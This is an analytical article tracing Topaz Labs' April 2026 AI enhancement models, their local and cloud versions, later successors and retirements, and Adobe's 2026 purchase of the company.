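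When Topaz Labs announced its next update on 7 May, Eric Yang called the new generation of models "our largest fundamental improvement in model quality in years". He said the basic design of the company's models had hardly changed from 2018 until the models that grew out of Project Starlight. This move to diffusion models is a better argument for the importance of the April release than the number of models in it. In Herb and colleagues' viewing test, Starlight Mini ranked above the older Rhea, which supports Yang's claim of better quality. But Starlight Mini came out in May 2025, so the improvement began well before April 2026.

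### A model that was already out

Starlight Precise 2.5 reached developers on 26 March, and Topaz Labs announced it in the Astra web application five days later. Only the version for customers' own computers was new in April. Topaz Labs labels it "(Local)" in the detailed list of models but omits the label from the opening paragraph of the press release.

The local version first ran only on Nvidia cards. AMD and Mac users got it with *Topaz Video 1.6.0*, which customers were using by 14 May. Topaz had to modify the model again for Macs and described the results as "reasonably similar" to those on Nvidia cards. By mid-May, the name Starlight Precise 2.5 therefore covered at least three slightly different models: one in the cloud, one for PCs and one for Macs.

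Wonder 2 had followed the same path. Topaz Labs introduced it in January as a cloud-only model and released a local version in February. The company at first mistakenly limited local use to customers with "Founder" status, but corrected this on 27 February (Topaz Labs, *Topaz Photo v1.3.0-v1.3.1*, 2026). In March, it added support for AMD cards, making Wonder 2 a headline item in three updates in a row.

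A local version can be very valuable to someone who would otherwise pay for every minute of video, but it is the same or nearly the same model, and counting it again makes a release look larger. Starlight HQ also appears twice, as a new model for developers in both December and March.

### Three lists of six

Topaz Labs described three different groups of six models in the last days of April. In its press release, the company announced six models and also mentioned six that run on NeuroStream. Two days later, it told developers about six new models in the API.

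| Model | Announced on 28 April | New for developers on 30 April | Runs on NeuroStream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denoise Max | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Super Focus 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High Fidelity 3 | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Starlight Precise 2.5 | Yes, the local version | No, available since 26 March | Yes, the local version |
| Astra 2 | Yes | Yes | No, cloud only |
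| Hyperion | No | Yes | Not known |
| Wonder 2 | No | No | Yes |

Hyperion replaced Starlight Precise 2.5 on the developers' list because developers had already had access to that model for a month. Only Wonder 3, Denoise Max and Super Focus 3 are in all three groups.

The press release doesn't name the NeuroStream models. Four of them must be from the April release, and Wonder 2 is almost certainly the fifth, since Topaz Labs launched the two together in March. The sixth may be one of the Starlight models the company added to its desktop program that month. In May, Topaz Labs named six "key models" for NeuroStream 2, the faster version, but the list included Face Recovery 3 and Hyperion 2 and left out Wonder 2.

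### Starlight Precise 2.6

Starlight Precise 2.5 may have been the first of the April models to get a successor on the desktop. Topaz Labs introduced version 2.6 with Topaz Video 1.7.0, which customers were using by 11 August, four and a half months after 2.5 first appeared. The company describes the new model as a reworked 2.5 with three sharpness levels. The highest, which is the default, should look about as sharp as 2.5.

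According to Topaz Labs' *Starlight Precise 2.6*, the model is up to 15 percent faster and flickers less over long sequences. The desktop notes list both improvements for Nvidia and AMD cards but don't mention Macs. Dirty-looking noise and faults in skin were common complaints about 2.5. A customer who tried the lowest sharpness level in 2.6 saw much less of the noise and fewer of the faults, and suggested making that level the default. Users who keep the current default may therefore still see these problems.

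In a notice to developers, Topaz Labs now calls version 2.5 a legacy model and plans to retire it no sooner than 9 December 2026. If the company retires it that day, developers will have had it for eight and a half months. The notice also covers Starlight HQ, a headline model in March.

Starlight Mini is older than most of the models on the retirement list, but Topaz is keeping it for VHS tapes, early film transfers and other poor sources. For the best results, Topaz recommends running Mini and then Precise 2.6. Running Mini and then Precise 2.5 had misspelt a customer's text, so users should check any lettering after the first pass.

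Retiring a model also matters to anyone who may have to explain how they enhanced a picture or video. Once the company removes the model from its servers, a developer can't reproduce the work there, even with the original file and a record of every setting. Version 2.6 may produce results that are equally sharp but contain different details.

### Wonder 3.5 and Wonder 4

Topaz Labs followed Wonder 3 with Wonder 3.5, released with version 1.7.0 of Topaz Photo, and Wonder 4, released with version 1.8.2. Customers had complained that Wonder 3 garbled text, and the company says Wonder 3.5 draws clearer text and fewer repetitive patterns.

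Wonder 3.5 also removes the 192-megapixel limit on local output. Users can now enlarge a picture by up to six times, or until its longest side reaches 32,000 pixels. A 24-megapixel photograph of 6,000 by 4,000 pixels can therefore grow to about 683 megapixels.

Wonder 4 analyzes and corrects each area of a picture separately. It has no strength setting because it adjusts the amount of enhancement for each picture automatically. This is simpler for someone with many damaged family photographs, but it removes the Low setting, so cautious users have a reason to stay with Wonder 3.5.

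The manual describes Wonder 4 as "currently Cloud only", which is awkward after Yang praised local use in April. But it also lists the graphics memory Wonder 4 needs on a customer's own computer, so a local version is probably coming. Wonder 2 moved from the cloud to the desktop within two months.

### The other four models

Topaz Labs marks outdated image models as deprecated in its list for developers. None of the four April image models is marked that way, so even Wonder 3 remains available.

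| April model | Status | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder 3 | Available, but no longer the recommended version | Wonder 3.5, then Wonder 4 |
| Denoise Max | Current | None listed |
| Super Focus 3 | Current, replaces Super Focus 1 | None listed |
| High Fidelity 3 | Current, replaces High Fidelity 1 | None listed |
| Starlight Precise 2.5 | Legacy, retirement no sooner than 9 December 2026 | Starlight Precise 2.6 |
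| Astra 2 | Not on the list of legacy Starlight models | None listed |

The entry for Astra 2 is the least certain. Topaz Labs puts its creative models in a different category from the Starlight models, so a list of old Starlight models is weak evidence about Astra.

Wonder 4 may eventually compete with Denoise Max and Super Focus 3, since Topaz Labs advertises it for denoising and restoring focus as well as upscaling. The company hasn't announced that Wonder 4 will replace either model, and photographers who only want to remove noise may prefer a model made for that.

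### Adobe buys the company

Adobe announced on 25 June 2026 that it had agreed to buy Topaz Labs, and completed the purchase on 23 September. The June announcement doesn't include a price.

Adobe (2026) gave two main reasons. Its customers increasingly combine camera footage with AI-generated video and need both to reach the same quality. Starlight Precise 2.5 suits this work. Adobe also wanted NeuroStream so that large models could run on customers' own computers, which it expects to be faster and cheaper. Adobe would presumably save money too, because jobs that run on customers' graphics cards don't use its servers.

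Large organisations were another attraction. Subramaniam described studios and broadcasters with decades of footage that looks poor on modern screens, and said Adobe would use its relationships with big companies to promote Topaz Labs.

Adobe's products already used Topaz Labs' technology before the purchase was complete. Subramaniam named Photoshop and Firefly, Adobe's application for generating and editing content with AI. Adobe also advertises a tool in Lightroom that enlarges photographs up to four times with Topaz Gigapixel. Gigapixel contains several models, so a photographer can't tell from the name whether Lightroom used High Fidelity 3, one of the Wonder models or an older model. In May, Topaz Labs had also released a panel for Adobe's video editor Premiere that sends clips to Topaz Labs' servers for enhancement.

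Adobe promised existing customers that it would keep the Topaz Labs brand, continue to sell its applications and models separately, and maintain the same level of support. It also promised continued investment. Yang was to continue leading the Topaz Labs team, and he joined Adobe's video and audio division in September. Neither announcement guarantees that prices will stay the same or that any particular model will remain available.

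RedShark News, a trade site for video professionals, noted in its report on the agreement that Adobe had set no timetable for adding the technology to its other products. Adobe has so far kept its promise about separate sales. Topaz Labs' *Black Friday 2026 Sale* (2026) offered up to 67 percent off some bundles and 15 percent off some annual plans for the company's photo and video applications. That promise will be harder to keep if Adobe builds the best Topaz models into Photoshop, Lightroom and Premiere, because it would then be selling the same technology twice, and Lightroom already has a denoiser that competes with Topaz Photo's.
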